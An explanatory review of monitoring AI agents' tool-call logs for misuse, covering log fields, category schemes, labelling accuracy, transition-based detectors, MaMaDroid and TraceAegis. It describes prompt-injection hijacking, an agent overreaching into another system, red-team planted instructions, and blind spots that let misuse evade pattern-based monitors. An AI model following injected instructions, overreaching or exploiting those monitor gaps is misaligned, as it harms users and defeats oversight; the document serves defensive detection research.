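# Classifying AI agents' tool calls by function to detect misuse

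## What an agent's tool-call log records, and what counts as misuse

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, querying databases, browsing the web and sending messages. A tool call is a single request from the model to use one of these functions, and the software around the agent can log every call. The ordered log of calls and responses is a trace. Model providers and security teams search traces for misuse, which means a person directing an agent to a harmful or unauthorised end. One way to search is to sort the calls by function, regardless of the tool's name, into categories such as reading, changing, executing and sending, and then classify the activity as misuse or legitimate work.

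### From a request to a log entry

A language model cannot open a file by itself. It produces a short structured text that names a tool and supplies arguments. The surrounding program carries out the request, and the response goes into the text that the model reads before its next step. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, which describes a system for spotting abnormal traces, write the loop as

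aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T)

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the history of earlier actions and responses, G is the objective, T is the set of available tools, and π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing the next action from the other three.

Developers can connect each tool to each model by hand, but this becomes impractical as tools multiply. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced so that any compliant agent can use any compliant tool. *Tools* (2026), a page of the MCP specification, describes the order of messages. A client program on the agent's side requests a list of available tools from a server. The model picks one, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

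A log entry for one such call might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 | Metadata |
| Account | acct_3381 | Metadata |
| Session | s_90c2 | Metadata |
| Tool name | run_query | Metadata |
| Arguments | all names and email addresses in the customer table | Content |
| Response | 4,212 rows of names and addresses | Content |
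| Response size | 310 kilobytes | Metadata |

Content is the text of a call's arguments and response, and metadata are the other facts about the call. The session identifier links the calls in one continuous piece of work, while the account identifier links everything one customer does. Without the two content rows, a reader of this entry would know that an agent ran a database query with a fairly large result, but not whether it fetched customer addresses or a product catalogue.

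Many logs lack the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a tool call. The tool name is a recommended field. Arguments and results are opt-in, with a warning that they may hold sensitive information. An operator who turns on this kind of logging with the default settings therefore gets metadata but no content. The conventions are still in development, so field names may change.

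*Agentic process evidence* (2026) reviews legal and standards texts and finds that none of them sets a format for recording an agent session. These texts include the European Union's rule that high-risk AI systems must allow the automatic recording of events. The most specific demand the paper quotes comes from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security standards. OWASP wants audit logs of security-critical actions to include the action's parameters, the time, the outcome and the identity of whoever approved it.

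Even a full log entry can leave out what a program did after the agent started it. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the log holds only the command that started the script and whatever the script printed. *AgentSpy* (2026) criticizes agents' own logs for this omission and proposes recording activity at the level of the operating system, including each program started, each file accessed, and each outside machine contacted. These records are a different and much bulkier kind of evidence, and most work on classifying tool calls doesn't use them.

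### Who holds which part of the log

The model's provider, the company that runs the agent, and a gateway (a program that passes calls from the agent to its tools) can each keep records of the same agent.

The provider knows which account made each call to the model. It sees the tool calls that the model requests, and it sees tool responses if the agent sends them back to the model. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), it does not see the program that runs the agent, the tools themselves, or the agent's dealings with the outside world. These limits affected Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions, so it judged each call in isolation. It could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample really took place, and it suspected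 that many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent, so a detector that needs sessions would work on those logs but not on the public API logs.

The company that runs the agent can log everything its own software handles, except the model's reasoning when the provider returns it encrypted. It also knows who has permission to do what, which no tool-call log contains. Snowflake, a cloud data company, tested a detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack systems to find their weaknesses. The detector at first found potentially risky activity for every participating user, but raised no alerts after it took account of the testing each person was authorized to do. This suggests that information about permissions can greatly reduce false alarms. The trial doesn't establish how much real misuse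 the detector would catch, because Snowflake mentions no deliberately planted misuse. Snowflake was also reporting on its own product, which it is about to release.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that connects the initiating request, the permissions in force, the tool call, the data touched and the time. A company could build that for its own agents, but a criminal who writes and runs his own agent will not share its logs. The model provider then has to do most of the detection, using the account history and knowing little about what the agent had permission to do.

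Liu and colleagues designed their system for a gateway, which can collect the input and output of each tool and the order of the calls, but not the user's prompt or the model's reasoning. Since a revision of MCP in July 2026, calls over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can read the name without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes a log of metadata easy to keep. The same revision removed the protocol's session identifier, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Developers can still link calls through trace identifiers, for which the new version documents conventions, but those are inside the message. An operator whose gateway reads only headers will therefore have the tool names but must infer from other clues, such as timing, which calls belong together.

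*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that some developers keep activity logs only for limited periods, partly because the logs can contain personal information. It recommends that they store complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation requires it. A method that relies on months of an account's history works only if someone has kept that history.

### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

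An agent can do harm without anyone misusing it, and Snowflake separates user-directed misuse from overreach. In user-directed misuse, a malicious person steers the agent, as when an insider has it bypass required approvals and transfer sensitive files to an unauthorised destination. In overreach, the agent exceeds or misreads a legitimate task. Snowflake's example is an administrative agent that goes beyond the approved diagnostics while investigating a service outage and tries to break into another system.

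Hijacking is when a third party steers someone else's agent. Liu and colleagues describe a tool response with a hidden instruction for the agent to ignore its earlier commands and execute something else. The person who set the task may be innocent, and is often the victim.

The three can leave the same trace in the log. Suppose the query in the table above is followed by a call that emails the 4,212 rows to an outside address. A departing employee may have asked the agent to send them, instructions hidden in a support ticket may have caused it to, or the agent may have been asked to send a consultant a summary and attached the whole table instead.

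In Liu and colleagues' notation, hijacking, misuse and overreach each have a different cause. A hijacker corrupts the history, hₜ, by planting text in a response. A misuser supplies a harmful objective, G. In overreach, the history and the objective are both sound, and the fault lies in π. A gateway records only the history, so of the three causes, only the hijacker's planted text is likely to appear in its log. Recognising misuse requires inferring the objective from the calls, and a careful misuser will disguise it by giving the agent a cover story or, as in another of Snowflake's examples, by splitting the goal across requests that each look harmless.

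### What the public test sets contain

Most public data for testing detectors comes from hijacked agents. Liu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing benchmarks dealt mainly with explicit prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. Their replacement benchmark has 300 abnormal traces for each of two settings, a clinic and a purchasing department. These traces depart from the normal order or logic of the work, but they may not involve any intent to harm.

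*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses two other datasets. The larger, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks tamper with a tool's inputs, its outputs or, in 81.9% of cases, both. For example, an attack might replace the right file path with a false one, or make a safety check return "false" when it should return "true". The smaller dataset, ATBench, has about 500 safe and 500 unsafe traces. It covers a wider range of misuse, including jailbreaks, in which a user uses prompts to get a model to break its safety rules.

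Results from such data only partly carry over to misuse. A tampered argument or response tends to be inconsistent with the rest of its session, and a detector can learn to detect that. A misuser's session may have no such inconsistency, because the request, calls and responses all serve one purpose. Jailbreaks are the closest attacks to misuse in Zavrak's data, and they were among the hardest to detect on a pooled version of the sets. Evidence about the harmful act itself should transfer better, because a hijacker and a dishonest employee who both want the customer table will each need a call that reads it and a call that sends it out.

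### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are misuse (invented figures again):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of misuse sessions that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are misuse, 80 of 125, or 64%.

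Most detectors give each session a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a session is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate sessions. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random misuse session scores higher than a random legitimate one. The table allows 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the misuse session scores higher in 81,000 of them, if there are no ties. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false positive rates that a busy security team can tolerate, so recall and the false positive rate are worth checking too.

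Precision also falls as misuse becomes rarer in the data. Attacked sessions make up 86% of RAS-Eval, so a useless detector that flagged every session would still have a precision of 86%.

### Three views of where the evidence lies

Views differ on which part of the log reveals misuse. One view is that the functional categories of an agent's calls, together with their order and frequency, are enough to distinguish misuse from legitimate work, so nobody needs to read the text. Another is that a detector must read the contents of the calls, because honest and dishonest work can produce the same pattern. A third is that the categories should name attack techniques, like those in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, and that a detector should track those techniques over an account's whole history.

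## How tool calls are grouped into functional categories

To count functional categories or study their order, an operator needs a list of categories and a rule for assigning each call to one. There is no standard list. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools, and it offered two as a starting point. Other researchers have drawn up schemes to study which tools people install, how long calls take, and how many published tools are copies of one another. None of these schemes was designed to detect misuse, and some merge calls that a detector would need to keep separate.

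### What the main schemes separate and merge

NIST based its work on a workshop with about 140 experts, and its main scheme sorts tools by what they enable a model to do. Perception tools gather information from sources such as databases, monitoring systems and internet searches, and all of them are classed as sensors. Reasoning tools help a model work something out, and their three types are planning, analysis and resource management, which includes memory. Action tools affect the environment directly and have seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions (a calendar, for example), physical extensions (a robotic arm), human interaction and agent interaction.

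File operations are classed as running code, so a tool that opens a file counts as an action even if it changes nothing. Sending data also has no type of its own. An agent could leak a document through a social media service (software extension), a web form (computer use), a phone call (human interaction) or a script (running code).

The other scheme from NIST combines a tool's permissions (read only, constrained write or write) with whether its environment is trusted. A programming agent in a trusted code repository can write in a trusted environment, while an agent that controls a whole computer can write in an untrusted one. This scheme is more relevant to leaks, because a call that writes to an untrusted environment may be sending data out. But a tool's label depends on how the agent is set up, so two companies could correctly label the same tool differently.

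Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applied the functional scheme to 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. Stein classified each tool by its "direct impact" (perception, reasoning or action) and its "functionality" (one of the eleven finer types). About 51% of the tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. The study covers published tools, and Stein had no logs of what agents did with them.

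File operations are classified inconsistently. Stein sensibly gives read_file as an example of a perception tool and edit_file as an example of an action tool, but the labelling instructions list file operations under code execution, a type of action. Agents read files constantly, so anyone building a detector on these categories would need to decide how to classify file reads before counting tool calls.

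The University of Washington's SyFI TraceLab starts from logs instead. It has published records of real work by two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, covering 743,819 tool calls by 52 users between September 2025 and July 2026. It keeps the tool names and timings but removes the inputs. To compare the two agents, which use different tool names, SyFI TraceLab sorts the calls into a few coarse categories:

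| Category | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Execute command | 73.4% |
| File write/edit | 10.4% |
| File read/search | 9.3% |
| Agent/task | 1.5% |
| Web/remote/lookup | 1.0% |
| Other | 4.3% |

These categories separate reading a file from changing one, but none covers sending data. That makes sense for a project meant to help companies run programming agents more efficiently, though it would be a serious gap in a detector of data theft.

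*Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how many published tools are copies, but it also uses nine labels to describe what the tools do. Three cover work with data (data retrieval, file manipulation and database access), and three cover running and building software (code execution, system operations and developer tooling). The remaining three are communication, API interaction (using another program's services through an interface) and "other". A tool can have several labels, which suits one that fetches a file from a web service. However, this also means that the shares add up to more than 100% and that one call can count under several labels.

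Sending emails and chat messages has its own category, communication, but uploading data to a web service would more likely be classed as API interaction. File manipulation combines reading, writing and editing, and database access combines querying and modifying, so copying a customer table and deleting it would get the same label.

Here is how the definitions seem to apply to five ordinary calls:

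| Call | NIST | Stein | SyFI TraceLab | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Action | Perception, going by the read_file example | File read/search | File manipulation |
| Edit a file | Action | Action | File write/edit | File manipulation |
| Look up a database record | Perception | Perception | No category of its own | Database access |
| Send an email | Action | Action | No category of its own | Communication |
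| Run a shell command | Action | Action | Execute command | System operations, code execution or both |

To catch a leak like that of the customer table, a detector needs to distinguish between reading data, changing it and sending it outside. None of the schemes separates all three. The finer types in Stein's study come closest, since messages to people have their own type, but an upload to an outside service would have the same type as an ordinary calendar entry.

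### Ways of assigning a label

The simplest method is a fixed table that gives a category for each tool name. SyFI TraceLab uses one, and a short table can cover most of a programming agent's calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the first release of the logs, counted 54 different tools for Claude Code and 31 for Codex. The three most common tools accounted for over 80% of Claude Code's calls and 95% of Codex's. A fixed table always puts the same tool name in the same category, anyone can check it, and it works on logs that leave out the content of the calls. It is much less practical for an agent that can connect to any of Stein's 177,436 tools, because somebody would have to add a row for each name, and calls to tools not yet in the table would go under "other".

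Word matching needs less upkeep. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) searches system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for words associated with thirteen families of capability, such as web search, code execution and browser automation. This identifies the capabilities a prompt describes, which may differ from those the agent has and certainly differ from those it used in a given session. Prompts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each describe the same twelve families. A detector that relied only on which capabilities an agent had would struggle to distinguish these companies' products, and would struggle even more to distinguish a misuser's session from an honest one.

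A language model can label a tool it has not seen before by using the tool's description. Stein gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tool's name, description and input schema (the list of arguments it accepts), and a summary of the server it came from. The model had to reply with the number of one of the eleven types, or "None" if the answer was unclear. The instructions included a few examples, which classified a tool that runs Python code as code execution and one that executes a trade as a software extension.

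Kim and colleagues did much the same with Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta. The median description of an MCP tool in their data was only 10 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a labelling model may have little information to work with.

Unclear definitions also cause problems. In their instructions, Kim and colleagues reserve the API interaction label for calls meant mainly to make a transaction or a change, and the data retrieval label for calls that only fetch information. But the sample answer in the same instructions gives both labels to a tool that only retrieves data. Most of the disagreements in their manual check involved tools that combine API access with data retrieval. This confusion matters because the two labels are meant to separate looking something up from changing it.

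In that check, Kim and colleagues judged 94% of 50 labels for MCP tools to be correct, and 92% of 50 labels for Skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents. With samples this small, the true figure for MCP tools could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The reviewers also saw the model's labels when judging them, which makes it easy to accept a plausible label.

Stein describes a harder test, a blind validation in which people assigned their own labels, which Stein then compared with Sonnet 4.5's. According to the main text, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model on direct impact 81% of the time and, where direct impact matched, on functionality 85% of the time. According to an appendix, however, eight people labelled tools and the other six labelled whole servers, so the figures for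 individual tools may rest on eight people's judgments.

Together, the two percentages imply that the human and model labels matched at both levels for about 69% of tools (0.81 × 0.85). The 85% slightly overstates agreement on functionality because perception contains only one type, so any tool labeled as perception by both matched automatically. If half the matched tools were perception tools, roughly their share of the whole collection, then agreement on the rest was about 70%.

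Some agreement is luck. If nearly every tool were an action tool, two people who labelled without looking would still agree most of the time. Stein therefore also reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure that allows for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the share of pairs of labels that would agree if the labellers had picked at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Pₒ is the share that did agree. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose labellers put 51% of tools under perception, 13% under reasoning and 36% under action. Pₑ would be 0.51² + 0.13² + 0.36², or about 0.41. If 81% of pairs agreed, kappa would be (0.81 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.68.

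Stein reports a kappa of 0.7 for direct impact and 0.5 for functionality. According to a figure caption, kappa measures how well the experts agreed with one another, and the percentages measure how well they agreed with the model. A kappa of 0.5 means that agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. Some of the model's apparent mistakes on functionality are therefore probably cases where experts also disagree. A better model would not remove these cases, though clearer definitions might.

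Labelling errors matter more for a sequence than for a single tool. If the human labellers were always right, and the model was right about direct impact 81% of the time with independent errors, it would label all four tools correctly in a session with four different tools only about 43% of the time. However, an operator labels each tool once, so the same error recurs every time the tool appears. A detector trained on these labels can therefore still learn what normal work looks like, even if some of the labels are wrong.

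Clustering doesn't require a preset list of categories. An algorithm turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and looks for dense groups. Stein clustered MCP servers this way to check a separate classification by type of work, then had Sonnet 4.5 name each group from its most common terms and five sample descriptions. A quarter of the items fit no cluster. Anthropic has clustered the tool calls in its own logs.

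Clustering can find kinds of activity that nobody thought to list, but it may not group tools by function. Stein's clusters include trading, weather, music and e-commerce, which are subjects. A trading cluster could easily contain both a tool that looks up share prices and one that buys shares. *UniToolCall* (2026), which covers a large collection of tools for training and testing agents, avoids this by giving each tool two labels, one from six functional categories and one from thirteen application domains such as technology or social communication. A detector could use both labels, because looking up a price and buying shares would have the same domain but different functions.

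### Why general-purpose tools break labelling by name

All of these methods label the tool, and each call inherits that label. This works for a tool that only sends cryptocurrency, but it fails for a general-purpose tool such as a shell, which runs typed commands. Calls to Claude Code's shell tool are all named Bash, whether the command lists the files in a folder, deletes a database or uploads a customer table. A browser has the same problem, since a click can open an article or confirm a payment. A better description of the tool wouldn't help, because the tool does all of these things.

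Stein finds that action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. General-purpose tools as a whole rose from 41% to 50% of use. A three-category scheme therefore puts nearly two-thirds of use under one label, and for much of that use it is hard to tell from the label what a particular call does. Stein concedes that the method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, and calls for finer action categories that would, for example, separate reversible changes from irreversible ones.

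Stein estimated "use" from downloads, but could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures from npm and PyPI, two public libraries of software packages. A download shows that somebody installed a server, not that an agent called it, and the figures exclude servers that people reach over the internet without installing them. The calculation also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server had one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each download would add one use of a perception tool and nine of action tools, even if the agent only read files. The direction of the trend is believable, but the 65% is not a share of actual calls.

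The problem is clear in the Washington logs, which do record actual calls. The "execute command" category makes up 73.4% of them. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* that 56.9% of all calls launch a shell command. The rest of the category is probably follow-up calls, such as those Codex makes to check on a running command.

Finding out what the commands do requires reading the arguments. SyFI TraceLab does this with a parser, a program that breaks a command into its grammatical parts. An agent can join several programs in one command, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, or one starts when another finishes. The parser splits the command at these joins, removes wrappers and folder names, and lists the programs in order. From a command that checks the state of a code repository, searches a file for a word and shows the first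 ten matches, it would extract git, grep and head. The parser uses no language model, and it fully identified the programs in 98.86% of calls.

The result is very different from the coarse categories. The most frequent program was echo, at 18.1% of all program runs. It prints text, and agents use it largely to report their progress. Next came grep (10.1%), sed (9.1%) and head (6.4%), which mostly search files or display parts of them. SyFI TraceLab concludes that the agents' shell work is overwhelmingly reading, searching and slicing files. When calls were classified by tool name, reading and searching files accounted for only 9.3% of them, and much of what was counted as executing was actually reading.

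The two agents also divide the same work into shell calls differently. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code's shell calls averaged 5.62 programs each, and Codex's averaged 1.53. A detector that counts calls would therefore count fewer from Claude Code for the same number of programs run. If its thresholds were based on one agent's normal work, they might be wrong for the other.

The program's name may not be enough to classify a call either. The program sed can display lines from a file or rewrite the file, depending on the options. Python can run scripts for any purpose, and Zhu and colleagues found that it made up 3.7% of program runs for Claude Code and 10.0% for Codex. To label these runs correctly, a detector would need the rest of the arguments, and often the script as well. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the log may contain its text under another call. Otherwise,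 the operator would need a record of the program's effects on the system.

Timing is a poor substitute for function when grouping tool calls. Zhu and colleagues studied how long calls take and found that Claude Code's shell calls ranged from milliseconds to minutes. They concluded that the type of tool isn't enough even to predict a call's duration, and recommended also considering the requested operation.

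An operator can read a tool call's arguments without storing them. SyFI TraceLab runs its parser while preparing the logs for release, stores the list of programs and how they were joined, and leaves out the commands. It also replaces unusual program names with codes, in case they identify a private project, but keeps the real names for 99% of program runs. An operator worried about privacy could likewise compute categories from the full text before deleting it, but nobody could later relabel the calls under a better scheme.

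These proportions may not hold for other agents, because Zhu and colleagues collected the first release from their own day-to-day work and all the logs come from programming agents. An agent that books appointments for a clinic might hardly use a shell. Labelling by name would work better there, provided each tool has one job.

### Counts and transitions in three sessions

Categories omit some information even when every label is correct. An example uses four categories, Read (R), Transform (T), Write (W) and Send (S), and three invented sessions of four calls each.

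- In session A, an agent reads sales figures, summarises them, saves a report and sends it to a manager: R, T, W, S.
- In session B, an agent reads stolen customer records, compresses them, saves the compressed file and sends it to an outsider: R, T, W, S.
- In session C, an agent messages a colleague to say that work has begun, then reads sales figures, summarises them and saves a report: S, R, T, W.

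A detector can turn a session into numbers by counting the calls in each category. It can also count transitions, the number of times a call in one category comes directly after a call in another (or in the same one). Four categories allow 4 × 4 = 16 possible transitions, and a session of four calls contains three. Leaving out the transitions that never occur, the sessions look like this:

| Feature | A (report to manager) | B (theft) | C (harmless) |
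|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transform | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R → T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T → W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W → S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S → R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three sessions have the same category counts, so a detector that uses only those counts must give them the same score. If it flags B, it also flags A and C, and only one of the three alerts is for misuse.

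The transitions between categories distinguish C from A and B. A rule that flags any Write followed directly by a Send would catch B and skip C, so nobody would waste time reviewing C. But it would also flag A, which has the same transitions as B, so half of its alerts would be misuse. Any rule that uses only the order of categories will flag both A and B or neither.

If the calls also match in timing and size, only their arguments distinguish A from B. The Send call goes to the manager's address in A and to an outsider's in B, and the Read calls are for different data. To interpret these differences, whoever reads the log has to know which address belongs to the manager and who was allowed to see the customer records, and the model's provider usually doesn't have that information.

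The choice of scheme affects which sessions can be told apart by their transitions. Under Stein's three headings, Read becomes perception, Transform becomes reasoning, and Write and Send both become action. Sessions A and B then become perception, reasoning, action, action, and they still differ from C, which starts with an action. But a harmless session that reads data, transforms it and saves two local files, without sending anything, would have the same sequence as the theft.

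Sessions are even harder to tell apart when the agent uses a shell. If it ran each step as a separate shell command, all three sessions would consist of four Execute command calls, and the difference between A and C would disappear. Reading, compressing, saving and uploading a file takes about as many programs as Claude Code typically puts into one shell command, so all of session B could appear in the log as a single call, with no transitions to count.

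## The view that the pattern of calls is enough

Sessions A and B, the report to a manager and the theft, have identical transitions, so the order of calls can't distinguish them. Someone who favours judging by pattern can answer that such matches should be uncommon where agents do routine work. A company often deploys an agent for one job, and the agent makes similar calls in a similar order every day. An attacker who wants something else will usually have to break that routine. A detector can also use data flow, meaning which earlier call supplied the values in a later one. If an email tool normally gets its recipient from the user but now gets it from a web page, that is suspicious even when the order of calls is normal.

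Comparing patterns of calls takes very little computing. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its pattern-based checks add less than 0.01 seconds to an average agent run, against 2.40 seconds if a language model reviews every action. Comparing patterns also exposes less private text, since analysts need only the categories. Because the categories describe functions, a detector may keep working after a developer renames a tool or swaps it for a similar one.

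### History: system calls and Android apps

The idea is older than AI agents. A Unix program can open a file only through a system call to the operating system, much as a language model can open one only through a tool call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls of programs such as sendmail, which delivers email, during normal use. They moved a short window along the record and stored the patterns of calls inside it, ignoring the arguments. In later runs, they treated patterns missing from the store as signs of an intrusion.

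Suppose a normal run is "open, read, write, close". A window of three calls gives two sequences: "open, read, write" and "read, write, close". If a later run is "open, read, execute, close", both of its sequences are new, although only one call has changed. The method needs no examples of attacks, because it learns only what is normal.

*MaMaDroid* (Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2016) used the order of API calls to detect malicious Android apps. Apps use the phone's functions through these calls, and the roughly 44,000 apps in the data contained more than 10 million different ones. To make the number manageable, the researchers grouped the calls into 340 packages or 11 broader families. For example, the package java.io covers file access, and the family java includes java.io and many other packages.

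They then described each app with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from category j to category k is

Pⱼₖ = Oⱼₖ / Σᵢ Oⱼᵢ

where Oⱼₖ is the number of times k comes directly after j, and the sum covers everything that comes directly after j. Using the four categories from the earlier example, take an invented session R, R, T, W, R, T, W, S. Three transitions start with a Read: one leads to another Read and two lead to a Transform. The probabilities in the first row are therefore 1/3 and 2/3. The full transition matrix is:

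| From | To R | To T | To W | To S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is all zeros because nothing comes after the Send. These 16 numbers describe the session. MaMaDroid describes each app with 11 × 11 = 121 numbers when it uses families and 340 × 340 = 115,600 when it uses packages. A classifier learns from labelled apps which combinations of numbers indicate malware, so this method, unlike the 1996 one, needs examples of malicious behaviour.

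The data included 8,447 benign and 35,493 malicious apps from 2010 to 2016. Mariconti and colleagues measured performance with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the training and test apps came from the same period, the version that used packages scored between 0.92 and 0.99. On apps one and two years newer than the training data, the system averaged 0.87 and 0.73.

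In an extended paper with the same title, Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues (2017) put the two-year figure at 0.75 and tested how much the order of calls contributed. They built a variant that counted the grouped calls and ignored their sequence, and compared both versions with DroidAPIMiner, an older detector that counts individual calls:

| Detector | F-measure after one year | After two years |
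|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid (order of grouped calls) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Variant (frequency of grouped calls) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DroidAPIMiner (frequency of individual calls) | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The order of calls helped after one year but not after two. Grouping calls seems to account for most of the durability, although DroidAPIMiner differs from the variant in other ways. These results are good evidence that broad categories can remain useful when the names of calls change, but weaker evidence that order matters.

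As the apps got newer, MaMaDroid mostly failed by missing malware, while its precision stayed high. After training on malware from 2010 to 2012, it scored 0.42 on malware from 2016. An operator could easily overlook this decline because most of the remaining alerts are correct.

The system also produced false alarms. In the tests with the newest apps, it flagged 164 legitimate ones, or about 7% of those it could analyse. One was an emergency app that texts several of the user's contacts, as the malware in the data typically does. As with sessions A and B, the same pattern served a different purpose.

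These results don't transfer directly to agents. MaMaDroid uses an app's code to work out every sequence of calls the app could make. An agent chooses its calls as it goes, so a detector has only the sequence the agent made in each session, which is much less to learn from.

A transition matrix also leaves out facts that matter for misuse. Each row contains proportions, so an agent that reads and emails ten files, one after another, has the same matrix as one that does this with ten thousand. The matrix also covers only consecutive calls. If an agent reads a customer table, makes fifty unrelated calls and then sends the table to an outsider, the matrix does not connect the Read with the Send. Two recent systems for agents use more detailed patterns.

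### A hierarchy of normal tool use

Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to learn the workflow of a particular agent from gateway logs. Their clinic agent, for example, fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks which departments suit the patient, and then fetches a checklist from each department. It can contact the departments in any order, so for a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it can start with either orthopaedics or psychiatry.

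TraceAegis gives each tool a level, so it doesn't need to learn every such ordering separately, as a detector that stored whole sequences would. It starts with the earliest position where the tool occurs in any normal trace, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. The keyword tool ends up at level 1, the department tool at level 2 and the checklist tools all at level 3, where they can come in any order.

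The system uses these levels to split each trace into short units. The trace above becomes two: keywords, departments, orthopaedics and keywords, departments, psychiatry. A new trace goes through two checks:

1. The structural check looks for units that never occurred in normal work. A trace that fetches a checklist before looking up the symptoms would fail.
2. If the structure is normal, a language model checks the contents. It has already summarised the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. A trace that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would fail.

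A trace has to pass both checks to count as normal, so TraceAegis is only partly a pattern-based detector. Its test data make it possible to see roughly what each check contributes. Besides the 300 abnormal traces, each setting has 1,300 normal ones. Half of the abnormal traces follow a sequence that doesn't occur in normal work, and the other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong contents. In the purchasing setting, TraceAegis caught the following numbers with five different language models:

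| Language model | Unfamiliar sequence (of 150) | Familiar sequence, wrong contents (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 150 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 150 | 109 |
| Qwen3-235B | 150 | 129 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 150 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 150 | 130 |

For unfamiliar sequences, the choice of model made no difference. Where a workflow is strict, a simple comparison with past runs finds every departure from it, which is about the best evidence in the paper for the pattern view. In the clinic, where the sequences vary more from patient to patient, TraceAegis caught 140 to 143 of the 150.

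The structural check is meant to pass the traces in the second column because their sequences are normal. Used alone, it could therefore be expected to catch only about half of the abnormal traces in the data, even if it worked perfectly.

Structure also helped with interpreting the contents. When Liu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and had a language model summarise whole traces from the clinic, the F-measure fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. Without the split into units, the model combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single muddled rule. So there is a reason to work out the pattern first even if a detector must read the text.

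With those two models, the complete system had a precision and recall of 93% to 97% in both settings. Liu and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, but their other figures imply one of about 3% to 8%. That is fairly high for work that follows a fixed script. A clinic with 1,000 legitimate sessions a day would get about 30 to 80 false alarms.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, from gathering context to writing a report. Staff acting as attackers hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before testing its findings. In other attacks, the agent ran a script where it would normally have followed a link. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies, a recall of 94%. The trial's reported results don't include how often the system flagged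 the agent's normal work, so it is unclear whether the number of false alarms would be acceptable to the company.

### Provenance graphs

The hierarchy describes which calls should come before others, but it doesn't trace a particular value to its source. Sequeira and colleagues trace values with a provenance graph, which has one point for the user's request and one for each tool call. An arrow runs from a source to any later call that uses a value from it, and the arrow's label names the argument.

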